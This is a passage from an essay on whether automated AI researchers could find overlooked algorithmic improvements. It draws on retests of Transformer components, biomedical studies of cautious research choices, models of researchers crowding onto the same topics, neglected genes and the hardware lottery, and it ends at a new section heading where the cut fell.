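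A large role for data is partly encouraging for automated research. Patel and Han credit Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, with the observation that many past data improvements are the kind an automated researcher could find by training models on different selections of data and comparing them. But most of the datasets in their study are selections from the same archive of web pages, and more careful selection can improve results only so far. Further progress would need new material, such as artificial data, which their experiment did not test.

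### What happened when researchers retested individual ideas

The small contribution from "everything else" includes many ideas that researchers published as improvements and most developers now use. Gundlach and colleagues retested several of them on a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, changing one component at a time.

| Change | Gain in training efficiency |
|---|---|
| Normalising before each layer's main calculation instead of after it | 1.87× |
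| AdamW optimiser instead of plain SGD | 1.67× |
| Rotary position encoding instead of sinusoidal | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU activation function instead of GeLU | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm | 1.09× |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | under 1.05× |
| AdamW instead of Adam | negligible |

(Normalisation keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range, and an optimiser is the rule that adjusts its parameters during training.)

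Four of the seven changes gave a gain of more than 10%, and none reached a factor of two. These are among the most successful ideas in the field, so a typical published idea would probably do worse. Some of the weaker changes may still be worth using for benefits this measure does not capture. RMSNorm and better schedules, for instance, make training more reliable.

The gains shrank further in combination. Gundlach and colleagues put back the older activation function, normalisation, position encoding and schedule all at once. Based on the separate results, they expected efficiency to fall by a factor of 3.55, but it fell by a factor of 1.33. Another way of reading the same training runs gives 2.7, so the size of the shortfall is uncertain. The researchers compare swapping in one older component to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car would run worse than the original Model T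 because its other parts don't suit the engine, so the test would overstate the modern engine's importance.

In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) describes a similar exercise on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2. His team chose techniques that kept reappearing in successive models because they thought lasting techniques were more likely to be real improvements. Layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention together gave a gain of about 3.5x. FlashAttention saves time and memory traffic without reducing the number of operations, so that figure may combine savings in running time with savings in operations.

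The measured gain from a single idea can vary greatly between studies. For rotary encoding, Gundlach and colleagues found a gain of 44%, and they cite one earlier study that found 10% to 30% and another that found 70%. All three found that it helps, but the highest estimate is several times the lowest.

An idea can also look good because the method it replaced was badly tuned. Researchers long thought SGD was inherently worse than Adam for training Transformers, but more recent work found only a very small gap with the right settings. Other ideas can stop helping when conditions change. A standard 2017 recipe for LSTMs included dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network to stop it memorising a small dataset. Dropout made the LSTM clearly worse on the much larger web dataset that Gundlach and colleagues used.

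### Gains that small experiments miss

Retesting ideas at small scale can also lead researchers to reject good ones. Multi-query attention, introduced in 2019, reduces the memory a Transformer needs. Its early tests used small models that had memory to spare, so the benefit was hard to see. Josephson's team also found no gain in training efficiency on their small model, but the technique became important as models grew.

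Mixture-of-experts, a design in which only part of the network handles each token, may be a larger example of a gain that grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues credited it with at most a twofold gain, based on other people's results, and treated that gain as constant. Forethought cites two later studies, one that found a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. The estimates differ widely, but in both studies the gain grows with compute.

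Testing a scale-dependent idea doesn't always require an enormous experiment, because researchers can sometimes see its advantage grow by comparing several small models of different sizes. Gundlach and colleagues detected the Transformer's steeper curve in final experiments that took three days on eight older chips.

The balance between model size and data shows the risk of relying on small experiments. The formula that Gundlach and colleagues derived gives the Chinchilla rule about a 2.6-fold advantage over the Kaplan rule at 10¹⁶ FLOP, almost none at 10¹⁹, 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10²² and about 18-fold at 10²⁴. Someone who had tested the two rules only between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁹ FLOP would have seen the advantage disappear and might reasonably have dropped the idea. Later researchers traced the original error in the Kaplan rule partly to the small size of the models tested, and also to a mistake in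 counting parameters and an unsuitable training schedule.

### Counting candidate ideas

A published or proposed improvement is therefore only a candidate, and failures and overlap can greatly reduce the combined gain. Suppose an automated researcher collects 100 ideas from the literature, each with a reported gain of 10%. If they all worked and their gains multiplied, the total would be nearly 14,000-fold. If half of them fail when retested, the total falls to 117-fold. If the survivors also overlap as much as the improvements behind the 7.9-fold total did, and deliver two-thirds of the expected orders of magnitude, the total is about 24-fold. If they instead overlap as much as the four Transformer changes did on the lower reading, it is about 3-fold.

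The numbers of ideas and failures in this example are invented, but the two overlap rates are measured. Either rate eliminates most of the four orders of magnitude in the original list.

Ideas that fail small tests but work at scale add to the total algorithmic headroom, though nobody knows how many there are. How much they add to reachable gains depends on compute. A large AI company already has the hardware to benefit from an idea that starts to help at 10²⁴ FLOP, but an automated researcher limited to runs of 10¹⁹ FLOP may discard it. An idea that starts to help at 10³⁰ FLOP contributes nothing on today's hardware, however easy it is to think of.

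## Why scientists choose cautious problems

An idea can also go unused because nobody has tested it. Scientists carry out only a tiny fraction of the experiments they could do. If they always picked the most useful ones, the untested ones would mostly be poor. Studies of biomedicine suggest that they often pick safe experiments that help their careers more than science. Biomedicine is very different from machine learning, but it has unusually good records of what scientists chose to study.

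### Science as a search through a network

*Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery* (Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues, 2015) models biomedical chemistry as a network that scientists uncover bit by bit. Each node is a molecule, and a link joins two molecules that appear together in a paper or patent. An experiment tests one possible link, such as whether a certain drug binds to a certain protein. The model describes each test by the importance of the molecules and the difficulty of the problem, both of which earlier research had found to matter to scientists. A molecule's importance is the number of links it already has, and a problem's difficulty is the distance between the two molecules, counted in known links.

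In *Scientists are playing it too safe when choosing topics for investigation*, an article on the study, Ball explains that a strategy in the model has five parameters, one of which sets how strongly scientists prefer molecules with many links. The researchers then inferred the typical strategy from patterns in millions of papers and patents published over about 30 years. This strategy was cautious. Scientists mostly built up knowledge around molecules that were already important, and this preference grew stronger over time.

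To find out whether this was a good way to search, Rzhetsky and colleagues simulated thousands of other strategies on a sample of the network. They measured efficiency by the number of experiments a strategy needed to find a given share of the links now known. The scientists' usual strategy did well at first, when many links near the important molecules were still undiscovered. In mature fields, the best alternatives were much more efficient. According to UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015), these tested riskier, more distant links as time went on, the opposite of what real scientists do. Publishing failed experiments also sped up discovery.

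### A network of six molecules

A small invented example shows how this can happen. There are six molecules, A to F, and scientists know that A is linked to B and C. That leaves 13 untested pairs, of which four are real links (A–D, B–C, D–E and E–F) and nine are not.

Suppose scientists always test the pair whose two molecules have the most known links in total, and settle ties alphabetically. The search goes like this:

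1. They start with A, the best-known molecule. A–D is real, but A–E and A–F fail.
2. The fourth test finds B–C. Two discoveries in four tests is a good start.
3. B and C are now better known, so the next six tests pair each of them with D, E and F. All six fail.
4. The eleventh test finds D–E, the twelfth fails, and the thirteenth and last finds E–F.

E–F came last because nobody knew anything about E or F, though it was no harder to test than any other pair. Scientists following a bolder rule would test the least-known pair first, while those following a mixed rule would choose cautiously for four tests and boldly after that.

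| Rule | A–D found | B–C found | D–E found | E–F found | Tests to find all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1st test | 4th | 11th | 13th | 13 |
| Bold | 7th | 6th | 1st | 5th | 7 |
| Cautious, then bold | 1st | 4th | 6th | 5th | 6 |

Even testing pairs at random would find all four in only 11.2 tests on average. Unpublished failures make the cautious rule still worse. If a second laboratory unknowingly repeats every failed test once, the cautious rule needs 22 tests and the mixed rule needs 8.

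The example was chosen to favor the bold rule, since half of the missing links are far from A. If the missing links were A–D, A–E, A–F and B–C, the cautious rule would find all four in four tests, while the bold rule would need all 13. *Efficient Measurement of Complex Networks Using Link Queries* (2009), a study of how to map a network by testing pairs, makes the general point that a strategy's efficiency depends on the network and on how many tests are allowed.

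The result of Rzhetsky and colleagues therefore depends on how well their network represents what there was to find, and it contains only what people eventually published. The simulation counts a real relationship that nobody has found as a failure, which can make bold strategies look less successful than they are. But a molecule enters the network only after someone has published something about it, so the simulation also leaves out molecules that led nowhere, on which a bold researcher in the 1970s would have wasted time. These possible biases work in opposite directions, and it is hard to say which is larger.

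The measure also counts every link equally. A new fact about insulin may matter more than one about an obscure compound, so staying near important molecules may be less wasteful than it looks. Equal counting would suit AI research even less. If most past gains came from a few large changes, as Gundlach and colleagues estimate, a strategy that quickly found many small improvements could still miss most of the gains.

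### How often scientists innovate and what they gain

Three of the same researchers examined these choices in more detail in a companion study, *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2013), which a sociology journal published in 2015. They built a network from about 6.5 million abstracts in MEDLINE, a database of biomedical papers. By 2008 it had 181,078 chemicals and about 85 million links. They sorted the links that appeared from 1983 to 2008 by how new they were.

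| Type of link | Share of published links |
|---|---|
| Repeats a known relationship | 85.8% |
| New relationship between known chemicals | 12.4% |
| Relationship involving a new chemical (a "jump") | 1.8% |

They also divided the first two types into links within a cluster of closely related chemicals and links between clusters, which made five strategies in all. The mix of strategies hardly changed in 25 years, even though the ratio of possible new links to known ones rose from 22 to 1 in 1983 to 188 to 1 in 2008.

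To turn these counts into a measure of preference, Foster and colleagues imagined a single average scientist who picks at random from the available links, but with a bias. If N is the number of possible new links, R the number of known links (counting every repetition) and J the number of possible jumps, the chance of choosing a new link is

P(new) = νN / (νN + ρR + J)

where ν is the bias towards new links and ρ the bias towards repeats. The researchers chose the values that made the previous six years of real choices most probable. As a simple example, suppose there are equal numbers of new and repeat links to choose from, and ignore jumps. Scientists who choose repeats six times out of seven then have a ρ six times as large as ν.

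The ratio of ρ to ν rose sharply over the period, and Foster and colleagues conclude that attention was narrowing. But the ratio also rises if scientists keep the same mix of work while possible new links multiply. The number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of chemicals, and many pairs may be unrelated. Foster and colleagues reply that scientists are missing opportunities even if an overwhelming fraction of the new pairs can be dismissed without an experiment. They may well be right, but published links can't prove it, because nobody knows how many untested pairs are actually related. *The speed of information propagation in the scientific network distorts biomedical research* also finds that scientists connect only a small percentage of the available facts about compounds, genes and diseases. It offers three possible reasons: lack of resources, lack of interest,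 and combinations that give negative results.

The figure of 85.8% probably makes scientists look more cautious than they are. It is a share of links, and an abstract that mentions ten chemicals contributes 45 links, many of them incidental. It also leaves out failed projects, so scientists could attempt innovative work more often than the published record suggests. Suppose, using invented success rates, that 80% of attempts to repeat a known relationship lead to a publication, but only 20% of innovative attempts do. Every 100 published links would then come from about 107 attempts at repeats and 71 at something new, so 40% of all attempts would be innovative.

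The evidence on rewards is stronger. Foster and colleagues found that, in the three years after publication, papers that only repeated known relationships averaged 8.38 citations, those with a new relationship averaged 11.00, and those with a new chemical averaged 12.90. Rarer strategies also had less predictable results. If a repeat project always led to a publication, a project seeking a new relationship would have to succeed 76% of the time (8.38 divided by 11.00) to earn as many citations on average, and one seeking a new chemical would have to succeed 65% of the time. Foster and colleagues think innovative projects are unlikely to succeed that often, which would make safe projects the better choice for a scientist who wants citations.

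The best project for a scientist may not be the best one for science. A project with an even chance of finding a new relationship has an expected 5.5 citations, against 8.38 for a repeat study that is certain to work, so an ambitious scientist would skip it. But it would be the better project for science if a new relationship were worth more than twice as much as another study of an old one. Such projects are a plausible source of overlooked ideas, because a capable person could see their value and still have good reason not to pursue them.

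Some scientists do choose risky problems, perhaps because they hope for more than a steady career. Foster and colleagues looked at about 241,000 articles by 7,594 winners of 137 prizes in biomedicine and chemistry. The winners introduced new chemicals, and new links within clusters, more often than other scientists. The difference was small in absolute terms but substantial relative to how rare such work is. This finding doesn't show that taking risks helps a scientist's career on average, since the sample leaves out bold scientists whose projects failed, and the researchers ask whether the winners were simply luckier.

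### Late recognition of novel papers

Three years may be too short a time to judge innovative work. *Funding Breakthrough Research. An Update and Research Agenda* (Franzoni and Veugelers, 2025) describes a 2017 study by Wang, Veugelers and Stephan of papers that cited pairs of journals no earlier paper had cited together. The study also took into account how difficult each combination was to make. On average, these novel papers received more citations than others, but they were more likely both to become highly cited and to be ignored or nearly ignored. The successful ones took longer to become highly cited. Novel papers also appeared in journals with lower impact factors (a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles) and drew citations from a wider range of disciplines.

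If so, Foster and colleagues' three-year count probably understates the eventual reward for innovation. If papers with new relationships eventually earned twice as many citations as repeats, for example, an innovative project would need to succeed only half the time to break even. But caution can still be sensible for a young scientist whose next job depends on the first few years of citations, even if bold work earns more in the long run.

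A new pair of journals in a reference list is only a rough sign of a new idea. A paper can cite an odd journal in passing, or present a radical idea with ordinary references. Franzoni and Veugelers describe a study by Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues that also used journal pairs but found that the most cited papers were highly conventional, with a small touch of the unusual. Measures based on the words in a paper may work better. In a 2025 study by Arts, Melluso and Veugelers, they were better than traditional citation-based measures at identifying Nobel prize-winning papers. That study also found that papers introducing new ideas attract more citations, so the evidence linking novelty to impact doesn't depend entirely on reference lists. The evidence for a delay, however, comes from the disputed journal-pair measure.

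### Careers, grants and review

Scientists are cautious partly because of how their colleagues judge them. In *Risky Business* (Musser 2026), the biologist Carl Bergstrom describes work with the statistician Kevin Gross on how scientists assess one another. Because they judge by results, even forgiving colleagues prefer a paper to an account of a good risk that failed. Many American researchers also depend on grants for their salaries, so they can lose their jobs if a project fails.

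Job security seems to make scientists less cautious. Musser reports on a study of 13,000 American academics in science and engineering, who published more and more in the years before tenure (a permanent post). After tenure, those in fields such as mathematics and economics published less because they branched out, while those in laboratory sciences published at the same rate or faster. This timing fits the idea that fear of failure had held them back, although academics also gain experience around then, which could also explain some of the change.

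Scientists who change fields are also less likely to write highly cited papers. A study of 26 million papers, also described by Musser, found that just over 7% of papers by researchers experienced in a discipline were among the 5% most cited, compared with 2% of those by newcomers. The gap was the same for young and old researchers, so reputation probably doesn't explain it. The researchers who ran the study think newcomers struggle to master an unfamiliar literature, and that the problem has grown worse as science has become more specialised. If so, staying in one field is a sensible response to the limits of what a person can learn.

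Grants add to the caution because funders have to judge a project before anyone has done it, so they favour projects that look likely to work. Bergstrom mentions a European programme for high-risk research which boasted that 80% of its projects had produced major advances. With a success rate that high, the projects can't have been very risky.

Franzoni and Veugelers collect several attempts to measure how funders treat novelty:

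- At the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a private funder, novel proposals were 1.5 to 2 percentage points less likely to win funding than conventional ones with the same average review score. The average success rate was 21.4%, so this was a reduction of 7% to 9%.
- At the US National Institutes of Health, scientists whose first grant had led to riskier work were 4% to 9.5% less likely to have it renewed.
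- At the European Research Council, applicants with a record of highly novel papers did worse. The penalty was larger for early-career scientists, except for those at top institutions.

The Novo Nordisk result is the most informative because it compares proposals that reviewers had scored equally. Individual reviewers did not mark novel proposals down, and the penalty appeared only after a panel met to choose the winners. In an experiment at Harvard Medical School, however, individual reviewers gave lower marks to the most novel proposals. Some novel proposals may deserve lower marks, so the Harvard result may not reflect bias.

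These penalties are much too small to explain why repeats outnumber innovations six to one. They may have a larger effect on what people propose. Junior applicants who narrowly missed a European grant later produced less novel work than those who won one, apparently because they were preparing a safer application. If scientists drop their bolder ideas before they apply, those ideas won't appear in studies of submitted proposals.

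### Which pressures an automated researcher would escape

An automated researcher has no career to protect. Only about 3% of the changes Karpathy's agent tried were improvements. A biomedical scientist who spent months on each project couldn't sustain a career with that success rate, but the agent lost only a few minutes on each failure.

An automated researcher may also move between fields more easily than a person. A language model has already been trained on text from many disciplines, so it should need less effort to learn a new literature. It can also record every failed test for other copies of itself to read, which would prevent the duplication that raised the number of tests under the cautious rule from 13 to 22 in the six-molecule example. This works only among researchers who share their records. Rival AI companies keep many results secret, so their automated researchers could still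 repeat one another's failed tests.

Someone must still decide which experiments get chips, however, much as a grant panel decides which proposals get money. This hardly matters for small tests, but a manager who has to justify the spending on a large one has much the same reason as a panel to prefer a proposal that looks likely to work.

Training could also make an AI cautious, by giving it an incentive like the one scientists face. If developers reward a model whenever an experiment succeeds, and give nothing for an informative failure, it will learn to choose experiments that usually succeed. The model also learns what a promising idea looks like from a literature that leaves out most failures. Musser describes a study of 41 million papers in which AI tools favoured established fields over new ideas. People were using those tools, so the study doesn't show what an automated researcher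 would choose, but it is a reason to doubt that automation alone leads to bolder research.

Developers could correct for this by reserving some experiments for unlikely ideas. *Against theory-motivated experimentation in science* found that simulated agents who chose new experiments at random developed the most accurate theories. Random choice is more attractive when a test takes minutes than when it takes a year in a laboratory.

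The comparison with biomedicine is also weaker because many machine-learning experiments are cheap. Human researchers in the field therefore had less reason than biologists to avoid risky ideas, and may have left fewer good ones untried. Those at AI companies also have employers who profit from a real efficiency gain whether or not anyone cites it. But human researchers lacked the time to follow up hundreds of ideas that would probably fail, so removing human limits should help most there.

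Automating research would help much less with ideas that only a large training run can test. A failed run is expensive whether a person or an AI proposed the idea, so an automated researcher would also have good reason to be cautious, unless it could predict the results of such runs better than people can.

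## How research crowds onto the same topics

Even researchers who don't mind failure can leave good ideas untested if they all pick the same topic. Each may have chosen sensibly, but the field would have gained more if some had worked on other topics.

Researchers crowd onto the same topics partly because most of the credit goes to whoever solves a problem first, so they choose the problems that look most valuable, even when others are already working on them. Work on a familiar topic is also easier to judge. Chu and Evans argue in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021) that reviewers with too much to read make sense of a new paper by comparing it with papers they already know, so authors tie their work to famous ones. Shared tools also contribute to crowding. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos explain in *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) that when many people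 adopt a technology, others invest in skills, infrastructure and compatible products for it, which makes it more attractive to the next person.

### Two researchers and two topics

Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021) model the race for credit in *On the Direction of Innovation*. They assume that whoever solves a problem receives its full value to society, so the crowding in their model can't come from underpaying inventors.

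An invented example shows the basic effect. Topic A is worth 100 if someone solves it, and topic B is worth 70. A researcher working alone has a 40% chance of solving whichever one they choose. Two researchers on the same topic together have a 60% chance of solving it, which is less than double because they partly repeat each other's work. Each is equally likely to solve it first.

| Arrangement | First researcher expects | Second researcher expects | Total |
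|---|---|---|---|
| Both on A | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| First on A, second on B | 40 | 28 | 68 |

The second researcher expects 30 from joining A and 28 from working on B, and so joins A. This adds only 20 to the total, whereas working on B would have added 28. The other 10 of the 30 comes out of the first researcher's expected reward. Researchers choose topics by the average return per person, although the field gains only the marginal return, which is what one more person adds.

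The race also makes people tackle good problems too soon. In Hopenhayn and Squintani's example, two problems are worth 3 and 1. One researcher has a 3/8 chance of solving a problem, and two working together on it have a 1/2 chance. In a single round, the expected total is 1.5 whether they split up or both work on the more valuable problem. With a second round, splitting up at first gives an expected total of about 2.55 and crowding gives 2.50, but both researchers still start on the more valuable problem. If it isn't solved in the first round, it can still be solved in the second, but each researcher gets only half of that benefit. When there are many researchers, each one's share is close to nothing.

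The loss in that example is only 2%. Hopenhayn and Squintani then extend the model to many problems and many researchers. If nobody can change topic, the number of researchers who race for a problem of value z is

m(z) = k(z/z₀ − 1)

where z₀ is the value of the least valuable problem that anyone works on and k is a constant. The best allocation has the same form, but with the square root of z/z₀ and a lower cutoff z₀. A problem worth nine times the cutoff therefore attracts eight times as many people as one worth twice the cutoff, when a little under five times as many would be best. In the cases they calculate, the best allocation is worth at most about 20% more than the crowded one.

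The loss can be much larger when new problems keep arriving and moving between them is costly. In a rough calculation based on the estimated value of patents, competing researchers achieve about 28% of the best possible value at one assumed cost of moving, and about 17% as that cost approaches zero. Lowering the cost doesn't help because it draws more people to each valuable problem, and all but one of them must then bear the cost of moving again without having won anything. The loss disappears only if moving is completely free and extra researchers never get in each other's way. In that case, the best plan is for everyone to work on the most valuable problem until someone solves it.

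If AI research works like this, it has many overlooked ideas, but most of them are worth less than the ones people have already found. In the model, researchers crowd onto the valuable problems and use them up early, while problems below the cutoff accumulate untouched. This conclusion assumes that everyone knows in advance what each problem is worth. If researchers misjudge a topic, it could be both neglected and very valuable.

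A company that owns thousands of automated researchers gets the whole reward no matter which of them finds the answer, so it has no reason to let them race one another, though it would still race rival companies. It would probably have to assign them different topics, since copies of the same model are likely to choose the same one.

### Neglected human genes

Biologists can measure neglect unusually well because they have a nearly complete list of human genes and can count the ones nobody studies, whereas machine learning has no such list of possible ideas.

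*Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues, 2018) combined data on human genes from 36 sources. The 16% of genes that scientists had described by 1991 accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015. Twenty-seven percent of genes had never been studied in a full publication.

When Stoeger and colleagues grouped genes by how much attention they received, the most-studied genes were three to five times as likely as the least-studied to show signs of importance, such as turning up in genetic studies of human traits, but received about 13 times as much attention. This is at best suggestive evidence that attention is out of proportion to importance, because grouping genes by attention guarantees a large gap in attention, and a gene that is twice as likely to matter may deserve more than twice the work.

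Their other tests are more convincing. They trained a statistical model to predict how many papers had been published on each gene, using 430 physical, chemical and biological features such as the gene's length and how much of its protein cells make. The predicted ranking had a correlation of 0.64 with the real one, and a model using only 15 features did almost as well. Earlier researchers had suspected that all 15 affect how easy a gene is to study with traditional methods. The same approach predicted public research funding with a correlation of 0.70, compared with 0.43 using only known links between genes and diseases. Funding and research effort seem to have depended on how easy genes were to study at least as much as on their medical importance.

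The limits of older tools no longer explain all of the neglect. Data that could help plan an experiment already existed for 83% of the genes without a full publication. One gene, C1orf106, had the second-strongest genetic association with ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease, but nobody followed it up until shortly before the study. According to *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, experiments that measure many genes at once often flag neglected ones, but researchers then leave them out when they write up the results. Data that people have already collected may therefore contain some overlooked ideas.

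### Slower turnover in large fields

Crowding may also make it harder for a field to notice newly published ideas. Chu and Evans studied 90 million papers in 241 subjects and found that the ranking of a field's 50 most-cited papers changed less from year to year when the field published more papers. The correlation between one year's ranking and the next was 0.25 when a field published 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 when it published 100,000.

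They also measured how often a new paper was disruptive, meaning that later papers tended to cite it but not the older work it built on.

| Papers per year in the field | New papers that were disruptive | New papers that were highly disruptive |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% |

Chu and Evans think that overloaded readers fall back on famous papers, and that new ideas arriving together compete for attention until none spreads. Consistent with this, they estimate that a successful paper published in 1980 in a small field took about nine years to join the 0.1% most cited, but less than a year in the largest fields. An idea that needs a decade to persuade people may not get that long in a large field. Artificial intelligence is among the ten largest subjects in their data.

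But citations are an imperfect record of ideas. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that reference lists grew in all five disciplines it examined. Longer lists make it more likely that a later paper will cite both a new paper and its sources, so measured disruption could fall even if the ideas were just as original. *AI speeds up science, but scientists should guide its direction* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2024) also found that between 1965 and 2020, the share of disruptive papers fell from 50% to 20%, while the share citing unusual combinations of journals rose from 35% to 55%, so scientists seem to have been combining old ideas more widely even as they replaced them less often.

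The direction of causation is also uncertain. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans acknowledge that a small field might explore until it settles on a fruitful set of ideas, which then attracts more people. They found that field size had an effect beyond that of the passage of time, but they could not rule out this explanation.

These results probably apply less to AI companies, which don't depend on citations. But a company still has to notice a useful method among tens of thousands of papers and decide to test it.

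### Topic concentration in AI research

AI research has become more concentrated by some measures but not all. Klinger and colleagues identified the AI papers among 1.84 million preprints posted up to August 2020 and used a statistical model to sort their abstracts into more than 500 topics. On two of their three measures, topic diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stagnated from 2017. The third levelled off earlier.

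They also compared random samples of 1,000 papers and found that research involving companies was less diverse on every measure. Companies worked more on language, vision and recommendation systems, and less on symbolic methods and health. The narrowest institutions seemed to include MIT, Stanford and Berkeley as well as Google and Microsoft, although the margins of error were wide. Most organisations did not become narrower over time, so the overall stagnation in diversity may have occurred because they were converging on the same topics.

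More recently, Bekkerman and colleagues measured the diversity of 2.5 million full papers published from 2015 to 2025 by how little pairs of papers overlapped in words and technical terms. Diversity stayed flat in physics and mathematics but fell almost linearly in computer science, with a slight slowdown after 2021. They attribute the fall to the field concentrating on deep learning and generative AI. Part of the fall may come from more uniform formatting. The share of computer science papers with the same five sections in the same order rose from 25% to 55%, and the researchers removed standard phrases only from biomedical papers. Their result is compatible with that of Klinger and colleagues, because AI can spread into new applications while making up a growing share of computer science.

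AI research moved to language models very quickly. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) analysed 80,814 papers from five leading AI conferences. The share with "language model" among their keywords rose from under 4% in 2022 to 19% in 2025. Over the same years, the number of papers on diffusion models, which generate images and other data by gradually removing noise, rose from 128 to 2,101. The shift to language models reached well beyond those five conferences. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) covers language model papers from 77 computer science conferences between 2019 and 2024.

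The amount of work on a topic can grow even as its share of papers falls. The five conferences accepted 8,733 papers in 2022 and 19,800 in 2025. Excluding language-model papers, the total still grew from about 8,400 to about 16,100. The keyword search misses some language-model papers, so the true growth in other topics was probably smaller, but there is no sign in these counts that researchers abandoned them. The number of overlooked ideas in a topic depends on how many people have searched it, rather than on its share of papers.

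Counting papers may understate concentration where it matters most, because a paper on an unusual design counts as much as a paper on language models, even if the second used thousands of times as much compute. Companies' largest experiments are probably even more concentrated on a few topics than researchers' papers are, but companies publish too little for anyone to check.

### The hardware lottery

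In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that a good idea may also lose because it doesn't suit the available hardware and software. The title refers to cases in which a research idea wins because of this fit rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Klinger and colleagues apply this to deep learning. Many of its key concepts date from the 1950s and 1980s, but researchers could use them at scale only in the 2010s, partly because companies had developed graphics chips for video games.

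Suppose a new design needs half as many operations as a Transformer, but the chip performs those operations at a quarter of the usual speed. Training then takes twice as long, and most researchers would reject the design. Hooker expects this problem to get worse as chips become more specialised, because straying from the usual methods becomes more expensive. According to *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025), common hardware speeds up progress on the ideas that suit it, but researchers may neglect others that could be better in the long run, such as generating text with diffusion models.

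Gundlach and colleagues measured the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM in operations, not running time, so how well it runs on available chips doesn't explain all of its success. But because people have spent far more effort refining Transformers, we can't infer from this comparison how good a neglected design could become.

Algorithmic headroom takes hardware as fixed, so it includes only some of the ideas that lose this lottery. A design that needs a new kind of chip is excluded because it offers no gain on today's chips. Another design may be slow only because nobody has written good low-level code for it. Automated researchers could write that code for many unusual designs at little cost, so such designs may be within their reach.

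### Copying good solutions too early

Crowding can also happen within a team working on a single problem. In *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, Brackbill and Centola (2020) ran 16 competitions with 180 people trained in statistics. The competitions came in eight pairs, and the two groups in each pair worked on the same problem from the same starting points. Each group had 10 people, except in one pair, where each had 20.

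Participants had to choose which variables to put in a predictive model, for example one that forecast a company's weekly sales. With 14 variables there are 2¹⁴, or 16,384, possible models, and the value of each variable depended on which others were in the model. The competition worked as follows:

1. In each of 15 rounds, a participant either added or removed one variable or copied another person's whole model.
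2. If a change made the model worse, the software restored the previous version.
3. In one group of each pair, everyone could see the best four models in the whole group. In the other, the members formed a ring and each could see only the models of four neighbours.

After the first round, the average model in the fully connected groups was 69% better than in the ring groups. By the end, the ring group's best model was better in all eight pairs, by 20% on average. The ring groups found the best possible model in four of the eight problems, and the fully connected groups never did. Both kinds of group tried new models equally often, but the fully connected groups had quickly copied the same fairly good model, so their later attempts were all in the same small area.

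This suggests that a company should not let every automated researcher adopt the best result as soon as it appears. It could run several separate groups and let good solutions spread slowly between them. The groups could still share failed tests immediately, since those give nobody a solution to copy. Brackbill and Centola did not test this combination of slowly spreading solutions and immediately shared failures.

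The advice also depends on the time available and on how the researchers search. Full sharing was ahead early on, so it may be better when experiments are so expensive that a project can run only a few rounds. Participants moved in small steps and could not keep a model that was temporarily worse, while an AI agent can rewrite a whole training program at once. Brackbill and Centola attribute the conflicting results of earlier experiments to differences in such conditions.

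Giving researchers different strategies is another way to keep them from crowding onto the same topics. *Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework* (Devezer, Nardin and colleagues, 2019) simulated scientists looking for the true model among 14 candidates. Some refined the current consensus, some ignored it and others repeated earlier experiments. Unconventional proposals sped up discovery, and a mixture of strategies gave the best balance between finding the true model quickly, staying with it once found and getting reproducible results.

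### Whether the crowd is right

Researchers may crowd onto a topic because it is the best one. Someone who dropped LSTMs for Transformers in 2018 was following a crowd, and was right to. If scaling up Transformers still brings large returns, it makes sense for much of the field to work on them.

Crowding can also make researchers more productive. People who work on the same design share code, datasets and well-tested settings, so two groups may achieve more than twice as much as one. Hopenhayn and Squintani rule this out by assuming that the chance of success with two researchers is always less than twice the chance with one. Where that assumption fails, spreading researchers across more topics could slow progress.

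A topic can be successful and still have too many people working on it. In the two-topic example, A was the more valuable topic, but the second researcher should still have chosen B. It is more useful to measure how much one more researcher, or one more unit of compute, adds to each topic. Duplication gives a rough indication of this. If several teams keep finding the same improvement within months of one another, an extra team probably adds little.

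Genome-wide experiments soon identified genes that might matter in COVID-19, but *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* found that scientists continued to ignore those that had received little study before the pandemic. This looks more like habit than a judgement about which genes were promising, although the analysis came early and could not determine how important each gene was. AI researchers, by contrast, moved to language models within about three years, so habit is a poor explanation for why they crowded there. But a race for credit would produce the same rapid move, and it could have drawn in too many people.

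Fair retests of neglected designs would be more informative. Researchers would have to tune each design as carefully as they tune Transformers, train it at several sizes, and record both operations and running time. If a design did worse on both measures at every size, with no sign of catching up, it was probably neglected for good reason. If it needed fewer operations but ran slowly, it was probably neglected because of the hardware lottery.

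Automated researchers make a more direct test possible because they can be assigned to topics at random, which few human scientists would accept. A company could randomly split them between popular and neglected topics, give each topic the same compute, and compare the gains that hold up in larger training runs. The trial would have to run long enough for the researchers to develop decent code and settings for the neglected topics, since the popular ones would start with years of work on both.

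## Ideas that were found late or overlooked

The history of science contains ideas that people could have used years earlier, as we would expect if caution and crowding leave good ideas unused. There are fewer of them than the famous stories suggest. Some were in papers that hardly anyone cited. Others followed from two published results that nobody had combined, and a few could have been tested with existing tools, but nobody had proposed them.

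### Papers that attracted citations decades late

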